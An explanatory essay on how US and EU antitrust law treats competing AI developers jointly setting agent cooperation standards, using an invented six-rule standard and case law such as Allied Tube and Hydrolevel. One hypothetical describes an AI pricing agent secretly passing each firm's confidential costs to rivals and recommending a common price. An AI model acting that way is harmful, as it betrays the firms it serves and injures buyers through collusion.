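# Antitrust limits on competing AI developers jointly setting agent cooperation standards

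## What rival developers might agree on, and how competition law reads an agreement

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what competing firms may agree to do together, including agreements on technical standards as well as prices. Developers of artificial intelligence have begun to write such standards for AI agents, which are systems that act for a person or a firm by buying, selling or negotiating. Some of these standards cover only the format of the messages that agents exchange. Agent cooperation standards govern how agents from different developers behave towards each other, such as whether they keep promises and whom they refuse to deal with. Most joint standard-setting is lawful in the United States and the European Union, but some of it has led to heavy penalties. Its legality depends on what a rule does, who wrote it and what the rivals told each other while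 writing it.

### Why agents from different makers need shared rules

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world, such as an airline's booking site. An agent can also work from a loose instruction, such as "find me a decent used bike for under $100", whereas a conventional program needs an exact one.

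In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had its model, Claude, trade real goods for 69 employees. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then bargained for them in a chat channel without a human approving any deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. Parallel runs mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice that they had done worse.

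The experiment needed very few shared rules, largely because one developer had made all the agents, the buyers and sellers were colleagues, and Anthropic had promised that the exchange would go through. The agents haggled in plain English, without a set negotiation protocol (a published format that lets programs from different makers exchange messages). That would not be enough between strangers using agents from different makers. An agent that receives an offer from an unknown agent cannot tell whom the other agent acts for, whether the offer is binding, or whether that agent walked away from its last five deals.

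Better training of each agent does not close these gaps. Chan and colleagues compare it to driver training, which is useful but does not replace traffic lights. In their analogy, the traffic lights are shared systems outside the agents, such as proof of identity, certificates, messaging protocols and "commitment devices", which are mechanisms that enforce promises. The case for commitment devices comes from economics. Two parties who would both gain from a deal may still fail to make it if neither can credibly promise to perform. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, is a familiar remedy.

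The US government wants industry to write these rules, and in February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to support industry-led agent standards. NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" without confidence in agents and a way for them to work together. Several protocols for agents already exist.

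Shopping through AI agents is still a tiny trade. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, compared with $40 billion in all payments. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents altogether, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

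Standards nevertheless tend to settle in small markets. A protocol gains value with each firm that adopts it, so an early lead can be hard to reverse. In *Agentic AI* (2025), competition lawyers Suarez, Berger and colleagues warn that the industry could become locked in to one or a few agent standards, which a developer would then need in order to compete. Competition law is mostly concerned with people outside the cooperating group, and Chan and colleagues say that better cooperation between some agents may come at those people's expense.

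### An invented standard with six rules

Suppose three competing developers make agents that buy and sell for users. Their staff meet over several months and write a standard with six rules.

| Rule | What the three developers agree |
|---|---|
| Format rule | Agents use one message format and prove whom they act for. |
| Promise rule | An agent honours every commitment it has signed. |
| Record rule | The developers pool their records of agents that broke commitments. |
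| Certification rule | Certified agents refuse to deal with uncertified ones. |
| Pricing rule | An agent does not undercut an offer that another certified agent has matched. |
| Timing rule | No developer ships an agent that goes beyond the standard before an agreed date. |

A single purchase can involve most of the rules. A user asks her agent, built by the first developer, to find a used bike. Agents from the second and third developers answer on behalf of two sellers, using the common format and giving proof of identity. One asks $65 and the other matches it. Under the pricing rule, neither may drop to $60. A startup's agent offers a similar bike for $55, but the agent has no certificate, so under the certification rule the buyer's agent does not reply. The buyer's agent signs a commitment to pay $65 on Friday. If a better bike turns up on Thursday, the promise rule still binds the agent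 to the first deal. If it backs out anyway, the breach goes into the pooled record, where the other developers' agents will find it. Each developer may also be testing a more capable agent that could buy parts from ten sellers and arrange for a mechanic to assemble them, but the timing rule bars its release until the agreed date.

The first four rules closely resemble entries in the catalogue that Chan and colleagues compiled. They hope that certificates will start a race to the top, since developers will want their agents to qualify if other agents prefer certified partners. They also note that certification can fail. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

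The timing rule has a looser parallel. Chan and colleagues imagine future agents that run AI companies and commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without safeguards, as long as others do the same. The pricing rule has no counterpart in their catalogue, although the developers who wrote it could argue that agents that undercut each other within seconds might push sellers into prices they cannot honour.

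### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American provision on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890. It declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would outlaw most commerce, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. An overview from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which may be lawful even though they stop competing with each other.

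A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A firm that decides alone to raise its prices or delay a product does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals watch and do the same. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint about parallel behaviour fails unless it also contains facts that suggest an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, illustrates the difference with AI developers that stop work on a dangerous model. Developers that sign a contract to stop together have made an agreement, whereas a developer that stops on its own has not.

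A jointly written standard usually meets the agreement requirement easily, because its text is the agreement. Cases in which rivals never deal with each other directly are harder. In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, one central firm makes separate deals with several competitors, and the competitors also have an understanding among themselves, which forms the rim. Suarez and colleagues explain that without a rim there has traditionally been no violation, because the competitors have not agreed on anything with each other. They expect hard questions about what counts as intent or agreement once agents act on their own.

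A court judges an agreement in one of two main ways. Under the per se rule, it condemns certain agreements without hearing any justification. The rule covers plain arrangements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets, and ordinarily agreements to limit output as well. Such agreements are so rarely beneficial that a full inquiry into each one would waste the court's time. Good motives do not exempt an agreement from the rule. Felstead gives the example of two AI developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can keep paying for safety research. A court could still apply the per se rule to them.

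Everything else falls under the rule of reason, the test in most American antitrust cases, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition in a particular market, often by proving that the defendants have the power to raise prices there. The defendants then offer a procompetitive reason for the restraint, such as a better product or lower costs. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit. Courts also use a "quick look", an inquiry that falls between the two tests, for restraints whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

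Only benefits to competition count in this weighing. Whether safety can count is still disputed, and one of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that Supreme Court precedent may rule it out.

The choice between the tests often decides the case, so defendants try hard to avoid the per se rule. One way is to show that the product could not exist without some agreement among rivals. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the American college sports association's limits on televised football. Such limits on output would ordinarily be illegal per se. But a football league sells games between its members, who cannot play unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players. The Court therefore applied the rule of reason, but it still struck down the television limits because teams can play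 football without them.

The doctrine of ancillary restraints rests on similar reasoning. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a lawful joint project needs in order to work. A restraint with no such project behind it is "naked". In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance retailer and a seller of building materials had built a store together, and each had promised not to sell the other's main lines there. Taken alone, the promise looks like an illegal division of the market. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that the firms might not have invested in the shared site if each could compete for the customers the other attracted. He wrote that "the Rule of Reason is the norm" when cooperation of this kind contributes to productivity.

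The joint project does not protect everything its members agree on. If the two retailers had also fixed the price of refrigerators across the city, the shared building would have been no defence, because building a store does not require an agreement on prices. A court can therefore treat some terms of a collaboration differently from others.

American firms used to have official guidance on how the FTC and the Department of Justice would approach such questions. According to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026), the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026. The FTC has published the agencies' questions, which cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing.

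### Article 101 of the EU treaty

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. This list is somewhat wider than the American one. A standards body's decision can infringe the article, so its members cannot avoid the prohibition by leaving the vote to the body. A concerted practice is coordination that stops short of an agreement, for example when rivals tell each other their plans and then act on what they have heard.

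The words "object or effect" create two routes to an infringement. A restriction by object, of which price fixing is the standard example, is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. To decide whether an agreement is one, the EU courts look at its content, its aims and its economic and legal context. The Court of Justice held in *Cartes Bancaires* (2014) that the category is narrow and covers only agreements that reveal "a sufficient degree of harm". Any other agreement is a restriction only if it has harmful effects, which the authority or claimant must prove by comparing the market with how it would have been without the agreement.

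An agreement that restricts competition by either route can still be lawful under the third paragraph if it meets four conditions. For example, an agreement among phone makers on a single charging plug would have to meet them if it restricted competition between plug designs.

1. The agreement has to improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. One charger now fits every phone.
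2. Consumers have to receive a fair share of the benefit. They buy fewer chargers.
3. Each restriction has to be indispensable to the benefit. The makers need to agree on the shape of the plug but have no need to agree on the price of the cable.
4. The agreement must not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The makers still compete on cameras, batteries and price.

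The firms must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions, and an agreement that doesn't is void. They also have to assess the agreement themselves, because the EU ended its system of advance approval in 2004.

Restriction by object overlaps a good deal with the per se rule, and American lawyers tend to equate the two. But a firm accused of a restriction by object may still try to satisfy the four conditions, however poor its chances, while the per se rule allows no such defence. The EU is stricter than the US on ancillary restraints. The Court of Justice held in *MasterCard* (2014) that a restraint is ancillary only if the main project would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable. A restraint that fails this test may still satisfy the four conditions.

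### Who can sue and what they can win

In the United States, several enforcers can challenge the same agreement. The Department of Justice can bring civil cases, and only it can bring criminal ones, which it typically reserves for clear, intentional violations such as price fixing. The maximum criminal penalties under the Sherman Act are $100 million for a corporation, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can raise the fine to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss if either amount exceeds $100 million. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute, which also covers some conduct outside the Sherman Act.

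State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have antitrust statutes of their own. A change in federal enforcement policy therefore does not by itself determine a developer's legal risk in states such as California or Texas.

Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, and for a large company they may be the greater danger. A successful plaintiff recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees, and can ask the court to order an end to the conduct. Each participant is liable for the whole sum. If three developers together caused buyers to overpay by $50 million, the buyers could claim $150 million and collect all of it from the richest of the three. That developer would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute.

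The main enforcement tool in Europe is the administrative fine, which the European Commission can set at up to 10% of a firm's total worldwide turnover in the preceding year. A developer with revenues of €20 billion could be fined up to €2 billion, even if its agents bring in almost nothing. National competition authorities also enforce Article 101. Victims can sue in national courts for their actual loss, lost profit and interest, but EU law does not multiply these damages.

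Firms that help a cartel without competing in its market also risk fines in Europe. Suarez and colleagues cite *AC-Treuhand*, in which the EU courts upheld a fine on a company that had assisted a cartel of heat stabiliser producers without making the product itself. They read the case as a warning to service providers, including providers of agents. A developer cannot avoid US or EU law by signing its agreements elsewhere. The Sherman Act applies to foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and the EU applies Article 101 to agreements that take effect in its market.

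### Why courts usually welcome standards, and how a standard does harm

Despite these penalties, American and European courts and agencies regard most technical standards as good for competition. A common format lets buyers mix products and switch suppliers, when they might otherwise be tied to one maker for every later purchase. It also lets a new firm enter with a single good component, without building a whole system. Rivals stop competing over formats, but the products that use the common format usually face more competition from each other. Suarez and colleagues expect the same from agent standards, which can keep any one system from being cut off from the rest.

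A standard is still an agreement among competitors about what they will make, and it can do harm in three ways.

Firms that control a widely used standard can shut out a rival by refusing it access or by writing the specification so that the rival's product does not fit. Suarez and colleagues compare this to a universal power adapter whose maker leaves out certain plugs. Owners of patents or copyrights in a standard can get a similar result by charging too much for a licence, so standards bodies often require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

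Withholding a certificate may be enough to support an antitrust claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner complained that an industry association that included its competitors had twice refused its product a seal of approval without using objective tests. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, even though the public would hardly notice the loss of one small manufacturer.

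A standard can also fix a term of competition, which is anything rivals would otherwise use to win customers from each other, such as price, quality, features, warranties or launch dates. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers short-term, interest-free credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price fixing and illegal per se, even though the wholesalers had not agreed on the price of beer, because interest-free credit is effectively a discount. A standard that fixes a term of competition injures customers, and it can do so even when every firm in the industry is free to join.

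The third way is to carry competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as future prices, costs or launch plans that reduce rivals' uncertainty about each other. A firm that does not know what its competitor will charge next month has a reason to keep its own price low, and knowing weakens that reason. Engineers can reveal such information in the meetings where they write a standard, because it is hard to discuss what a future product must support without revealing what is in development. Agents can also pass it between firms once the system is running. Suarez and colleagues imagine five manufacturers that each give the same agent their costs and capacity and ask it for the most profitable price. The agent may use each firm's figures to advise the other four, and may recommend one price to all of them, without any of the five knowing.

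A firm's liability can depend heavily on what it knows. In British cases over football kits, toys and dairy products, the competition authorities found that businesses had passed sensitive information to competitors through an intermediary. A business that did not know the intermediary would pass its information on has a defence, but the intermediary and the recipient remain liable.

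## Allied Tube v. Indian Head: packing the vote on an electrical standard

The leading American case on how rivals may vote on a standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), which concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. A steel company had paid for more than a hundred people to join a standards body to vote against plastic conduit. AI developers who certify agents could end up in a similar position, since some of the agents they vote on will belong to competitors.

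### The vote in Boston

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private body with members from industry, trade unions, insurance, medicine, fire services and government. Every three years it publishes the National Electrical Code, which ran to about 700 pages in the 1980s. The Code becomes law only when a legislature adopts it, but most do. In the argument transcript for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Marvin Frankel, the steel company's lawyer, said 26 states had adopted it word for word and another 19 with amendments. Insurers, inspectors, contractors and private testing laboratories also relied on the Code, so a product outside it was hard to sell even in places that had not enacted it.

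The Code allowed steel conduit. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, proposed that the Code also allow flexible plastic conduit made of polyvinyl chloride. Approval would have let Carlon compete with the steel makers in most of the country. The expert panel responsible for that part of the Code first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979. Carlon then needed only a simple majority of the members who came to the association's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

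Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit new members just to vote against the proposal. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC filed in October 1986. The recruits included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies had about 230 votes. The proposal lost by 394 to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

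Carlon lost its appeals inside the association and sued in 1981. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It also found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. It awarded $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling.

The steel companies' safety concern had some basis. Frankel told the justices that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire, and Justice Antonin Scalia's questions suggest that the jury thought Allied's fears were partly sincere. The Code later allowed the product in buildings of up to three storeys. Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, said that the association dropped that limit in 1987.

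### Why lobbying is immune and the vote was not

Allied's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965. The doctrine allows firms to jointly ask the government for a law or regulation, even if their aim is to eliminate a competitor. In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and passed off their own views as those of citizens and civic groups. The Court found the campaign distasteful but held that the Sherman Act did not apply, because Congress wrote the Act to regulate business and the railroads were engaged in politics. A broader reading would also have raised doubts under the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government.

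Frankel argued that voting on the Code was effectively lobbying. States wrote the Code into law, so anyone who wanted to change electrical law had to start with the Code. The trial judge agreed, describing the NFPA as "akin to a legislature," and set aside the jury's verdict. The court of appeals unanimously reinstated Carlon's win, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for refusing immunity. The association had no official authority, and many of its members did business with each other and stood to gain from less competition. It did not become a legislature just because legislatures regularly adopted its work. A group's sincere hope of influencing the government is also not enough for immunity. Yerman had given the justices the example of service station owners who jointly stopped selling petrol to push the government into raising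 price supports. The courts held them liable for the boycott even though they wanted a political result.

The Court's last reason, which matters most for people who write standards, was that politics is openly partisan, whereas a standards body is supposed to judge products on their merits. A standard's benefit to buyers depends on safeguards that stop members with an economic interest from biasing the result. Allied had kept to the letter of the NFPA's rules, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. Otherwise an association could make its members' conduct lawful by adopting weak rules.

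In their brief, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that more than 420 private American organisations had issued some 32,000 standards, and that government regulations incorporated many of them. The agencies feared that a win for Allied would put much of this work beyond the reach of antitrust law. They added that Allied had reversed its position and "was correct the first time", when it suited the company to argue in an earlier lawsuit that the NFPA was not a government body.

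Two of the precedents in the brief bear on agent standards. In *Continental Ore* (1962), the Canadian government had appointed a private company to buy and allocate vanadium during World War II, and the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a firm accused of using that company to shut out a competitor. In *Litton* (1983), AT&T had required customers to use a special device when connecting other firms' equipment to its network. AT&T claimed immunity because it had filed the requirement with the federal telecommunications regulator, but the claim failed because AT&T itself had decided to impose the requirement.

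AI developers are therefore free to jointly ask Congress or California to require certificates for agents. If they adopt the requirement among themselves first, hoping that a legislature will follow does not protect them from antitrust liability. NIST's support for industry-led agent standards would probably not protect them either, since the industry would still be making the decisions.

### What the Court left open

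The decision is narrow. It denies immunity to an economically interested party that exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants, and only for harm that the standard does "of its own force in the marketplace". Yerman said that Carlon had sought damages only for such harm, such as sales lost in places where the Code was not law. Frankel disputed that the trial evidence had separated those sales from the rest. The Court did not decide whether a firm in Allied's position must also pay for sales lost because a state enacted the exclusion.

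The Court did not decide whether packing the meeting violated the Sherman Act. Allied had asked it to rule on that point, but the Court dismissed that part of the case, as Breyer (1988) later noted in *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*. This left the jury's verdict in place without the Court's endorsement. A defendant who loses Noerr immunity can still win under the rule of reason.

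The hardest open question is where ordinary organising ends and packing begins. Scalia asked what would have happened if Allied had only phoned its friends among the existing members, told them plastic conduit would hurt their business and urged them to attend. Yerman thought this would probably have been lawful. He also did not object to joint pamphlets, or even lessons in public speaking, as long as the data were correct. But he said Allied could not bring in voters who knew nothing about the product and had no interest in the debate.

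Scalia said that people who take part in standards bodies need to know what will expose them to treble damages. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that if everything is a matter of degree, every such case will have to go to a jury. Their concern is reasonable, because an engineer who has to guess what the law allows may prefer to stay away from the meeting. Both nevertheless joined the majority, while Justices Byron White and Sandra Day O'Connor dissented.

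*Clamp-All* helps somewhat in drawing the line. Clamp-All made pipe couplings, and a trade association of pipe manufacturers sold a cheaper kind. Both wanted a favourable standard from a society of sanitary engineers. A subcommittee first recommended a version that suited Clamp-All, when only one person from the association was present. The association then wrote to its members urging them to attend the next meeting. Six of the 16 attendees were its members, and the subcommittee switched to the association's proposal.

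Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, saw nothing improper in this. The association had made a proposal and brought in its own members, who worked in the trade, to vote, whereas Allied had hired many lay voters. Breyer held that a challenger must show, at a minimum, that the defendants blocked a standard that would have helped it and did so by unfair or improper means. Clamp-All could show neither, and the society had ultimately adopted no standard.

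### A seal of approval and a supply of gas

A biased vote does little damage if buyers can ignore the result. In *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the gas burner without a seal of approval, buyers could not ignore it because the defendants included two gas utilities and two pipeline companies. The Court reasoned that nobody will buy gas burners, "whatever may be their virtues", without gas to run them. It treated a joint refusal to supply the gas as a type of restraint the Sherman Act forbids by its nature, so the manufacturer did not have to show injury to the public at large. The Court took the manufacturer's account as true because it had only the complaint before it.

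Consolidated Metal Products made sucker rods, the steel rods that connect a pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery at the top. It had found a cheaper way to make them, in three pieces instead of one, and sold nearly 12 million feet of them in 1981. It then applied for the American Petroleum Institute's monogram, a mark for equipment that meets the institute's specifications. The institute took almost two years to grant it, and Consolidated sued over the delay.

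Judge Wisdom (1988) ruled against Consolidated in *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute*, holding that even an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not violate Section 1 without something more. Oil companies were free to buy rods without the institute's monogram, and many did. He compared the monogram to a favourable review in *Consumer Reports*. Buyers rely on such a mark because it saves them from testing products themselves. If the institute judged products badly, buyers would gradually notice and stop relying on the monogram, and in the meantime a manufacturer could offer a warranty, free samples or independent tests.

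This reasoning is persuasive for oil companies, which buy rods in bulk and can see when one breaks. It is weaker for consumers who cannot easily judge quality. In Anthropic's experiment, people with the weaker agent did not notice that they had done worse. Such people would also be slow to notice an unreliable certificate.

Wisdom also explained when a refusal to certify is illegal per se. He relied on *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), in which the Supreme Court had observed that its per se boycott cases generally involved firms, often dominant ones, that cut a competitor off from customers or suppliers it needed. The gas companies in *Radiant Burners* fit that description, but the petroleum institute did not, because it only published an opinion. The antitrust scholar Lawrence Sullivan had argued that even a purely advisory standard should be illegal per se if it is unreasonable.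 Wisdom rejected this view because he feared that courts would become review boards for every standards committee and that the threat of treble damages would discourage people from writing useful standards.

The ruling does not protect every advisory certificate. The committee that doubted Consolidated's rods was made up of buyers, who had no reason to want a supplier out of the market. By the time of the appeal, Consolidated had also dropped its claim that competing manufacturers had conspired with the institute. A company that could prove such a conspiracy would have a much stronger case, even if customers remained free to buy its products.

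### The letter on official stationery

The standards body itself can also be liable, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). The society was a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, and 46 states had adopted its boiler safety code, which required a device that shuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel then brought out a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

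One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and they decided to send the society a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared a reply that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. A full-time employee of the society signed the reply, and it went out on the society's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

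The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The U.S. Supreme Court still held it liable, because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it and customers had trusted its name. The Court reasoned that the society could best prevent such abuse. If an organization were liable only for acts it had knowingly approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

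### How the certification rule would fare

Suppose the startup in the six-rule example sues the three developers. Its $55 bike never reached the user because its agent had no certificate.

The startup's best argument is that the agents refuse to deal with it. In *Consolidated Metal Products* the buyers could still choose the uncertified rod, but here the user never learns that the cheaper bike exists. The startup depends on her agent roughly as the burner maker depended on the gas supply. Whether a court would apply the per se rule probably depends on how much of the market the three developers control. If their agents handle 80% of purchases made through agents, the startup has lost most of its possible customers. At 5%, it can sell to the rest, and a court would almost certainly use the rule of reason.

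The developers could reply that people still do nearly all their shopping without an agent, so the startup has plenty of other ways to reach buyers. They could also say that an agent without a certificate may be a fraud. The second point is serious, but the user's agent could pass on the $55 offer with a warning that nobody has tested the seller's agent. Under the rule of reason, the startup could win by showing that this would protect users as well as withholding the offer would.

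A small change to the rule would remove most of the risk. The standard could define only what a certificate means, and each developer could decide alone how its agents treat uncertified agents. The certificate would then resemble the petroleum institute's monogram. If all three developers later chose to ignore uncertified agents, the startup would need evidence that they had agreed to do so.

The developers would still have to decide who votes on certificates. Only the three of them vote now, and all three compete with the startup. When a justice asked Frankel whether Noerr would protect the steel makers if the NFPA had given them a veto over any change to the Code, he conceded that it would not. The certification rule gives the developers something close to that veto. They could weaken it by giving votes to retailers, consumer groups and independent testers, and by barring any member from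 paying another's dues. The EU's guidelines on standards also favour open participation and transparent procedures.

Clear tests would also help. Unlike the tests alleged in *Radiant Burners*, the petroleum institute's specification gave figures and diagrams for the strength of the steel and the dimensions of the joints. A comparable test might require an agent to prove whom it acts for and to honour at least 990 of 1,000 signed commitments in a trial. Requiring "trustworthy conduct", as judged by a competitor's engineers, would risk a lawsuit.

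If a certificate requires compliance with all six rules, including the pricing rule, an agent that undercuts a matched offer cannot get one. The certification rule would then penalize agents for offering discounts, and objective testing would not fix that problem.

A right of appeal is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid antitrust liability. Wisdom noted that antitrust law does not in itself require a fair procedure, and the petroleum institute won even though Consolidated complained that there was no way to appeal. Carlon had a full appeal and still won its case against Allied. However, an appeal to people who do not compete with the applicant would be good evidence that a refusal rested on the merits.

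*Hydrolevel* suggests one more precaution for after the certificates go out. Suppose a retailer asks the certification body whether the startup's agent meets the promise rule, and the engineer who drafts the answer works for one of the three developers. If a slanted answer goes out under the body's name, the body may have to pay treble damages. It should therefore keep the developers' staff away from questions about competitors and have someone independent check each answer before it is sent.

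## Carmakers and pollution controls: joint technical work that limited competition

Rivals can restrict competition through joint technical work even if they shut nobody out. American carmakers in the 1950s and 1960s, and German carmakers half a century later, cooperated on equipment that cleans exhaust gas. Antitrust authorities didn't object to that goal, but they accused both groups of also agreeing to limit how quickly they introduced the equipment or how well it cleaned. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed to hold back their most capable agents.

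### The smog agreement of 1955

In the early 1950s researchers traced much of America's smog to cars, and the public pressed the carmakers to act. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a judge's opinion in a later group of lawsuits, describes their response. On July 1, 1955, the companies signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution devices. They also agreed to exchange all their technical data on the devices through a committee of their trade association. No company could publish its data, announce a device or offer it to the public unless the others agreed.

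The arrangement allowed a device invented by one company to go into every American car. But a company that has to share an invention with its rivals gains little by inventing it first. The requirement for consent was worse, because it let the slowest company hold back the rest.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The alleged conspiracy ran from 1953 to 1969, according to the history website The Pop History Dig.

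The department also alleged that the carmakers had installed some devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones, as Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported. Two outside firms, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, had developed exhaust controls, but the carmakers rejected these controls and adopted two systems of their own. Chrysler replied that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

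States and cities that later sued gave dates for the alleged delay of one device, positive crankcase ventilation, which sends the gases that leak past an engine's pistons back into the engine to burn. They contended that the carmakers could have installed it from the 1960 model year but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country. They said a more complete version was ready for the 1961 models but did not reach all new American cars until 1968.

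Nobody proved the allegations in court. A grand jury examined the evidence for 18 months without indicting anyone. In October 1969 the government and the carmakers settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial, and the carmakers admitted nothing. Several states and cities tried to block the settlement because they wanted an admission to use in their own claims for treble damages. A private plaintiff can rely on a judgment the government wins at trial, but not on a decree like this one. The court approved the settlement over their objections, but kept the grand jury's evidence available to plaintiffs who could show good cause.

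### What the decree banned

The 1969 decree prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the decree lapse. *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1982) set that agreement aside because the department had skipped the public comment that federal law requires.

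In 1982, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the earlier judgment with a narrower *Modified Final Judgment*, which ran for five more years. It still barred the carmakers from agreeing "to delay installation" of pollution devices or otherwise restraining each other's decisions about when to install them. Read literally, that wording would also cover a shared deadline, since a deadline restrains a company that wants to install a device later.

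The judgment allowed the carmakers to continue otherwise lawful joint research and to send regulators joint statements, but it barred them from agreeing not to send individual ones. A regulator who asks whether a device is feasible needs to hear from the company that thinks it is, even if the other three disagree. The judgment also required the carmakers to license their older shared patents royalty-free to anyone, and to send the Justice Department a copy of any new agreement that restricted publicity about research.

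### Why the states' suits failed

After the settlement, the states sought their own remedy. In *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, Tausend, Dwyer and Atkins (1970) asked the Supreme Court to hear a case brought by 15 states with a combined population of 65.9 million. The states wanted an order requiring the carmakers to pursue an accelerated research programme. The Court declined, leaving the matter to the lower courts.

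In 1973, an appeals court ruled that the states could not claim treble damages on behalf of their citizens, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The states could still seek court orders, and they and other plaintiffs mainly wanted one requiring the carmakers to fit pollution-control devices, at the carmakers' expense, to cars already on the road. Judge Manuel Real assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay pollution controls, but he still dismissed more than 30 suits. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, while the plaintiffs wanted cleaner air and were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". By then the plaintiffs conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy". The appeals court upheld the dismissal because the harm was environmental and "not economic in the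 antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

The smog case is a weak precedent because no court ruled that the carmakers had broken the law, and Real wrote that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself. The case is better evidence that the Justice Department will challenge an understanding about when each company may bring a finished improvement to market.

### The German carmakers and the AdBlue tank

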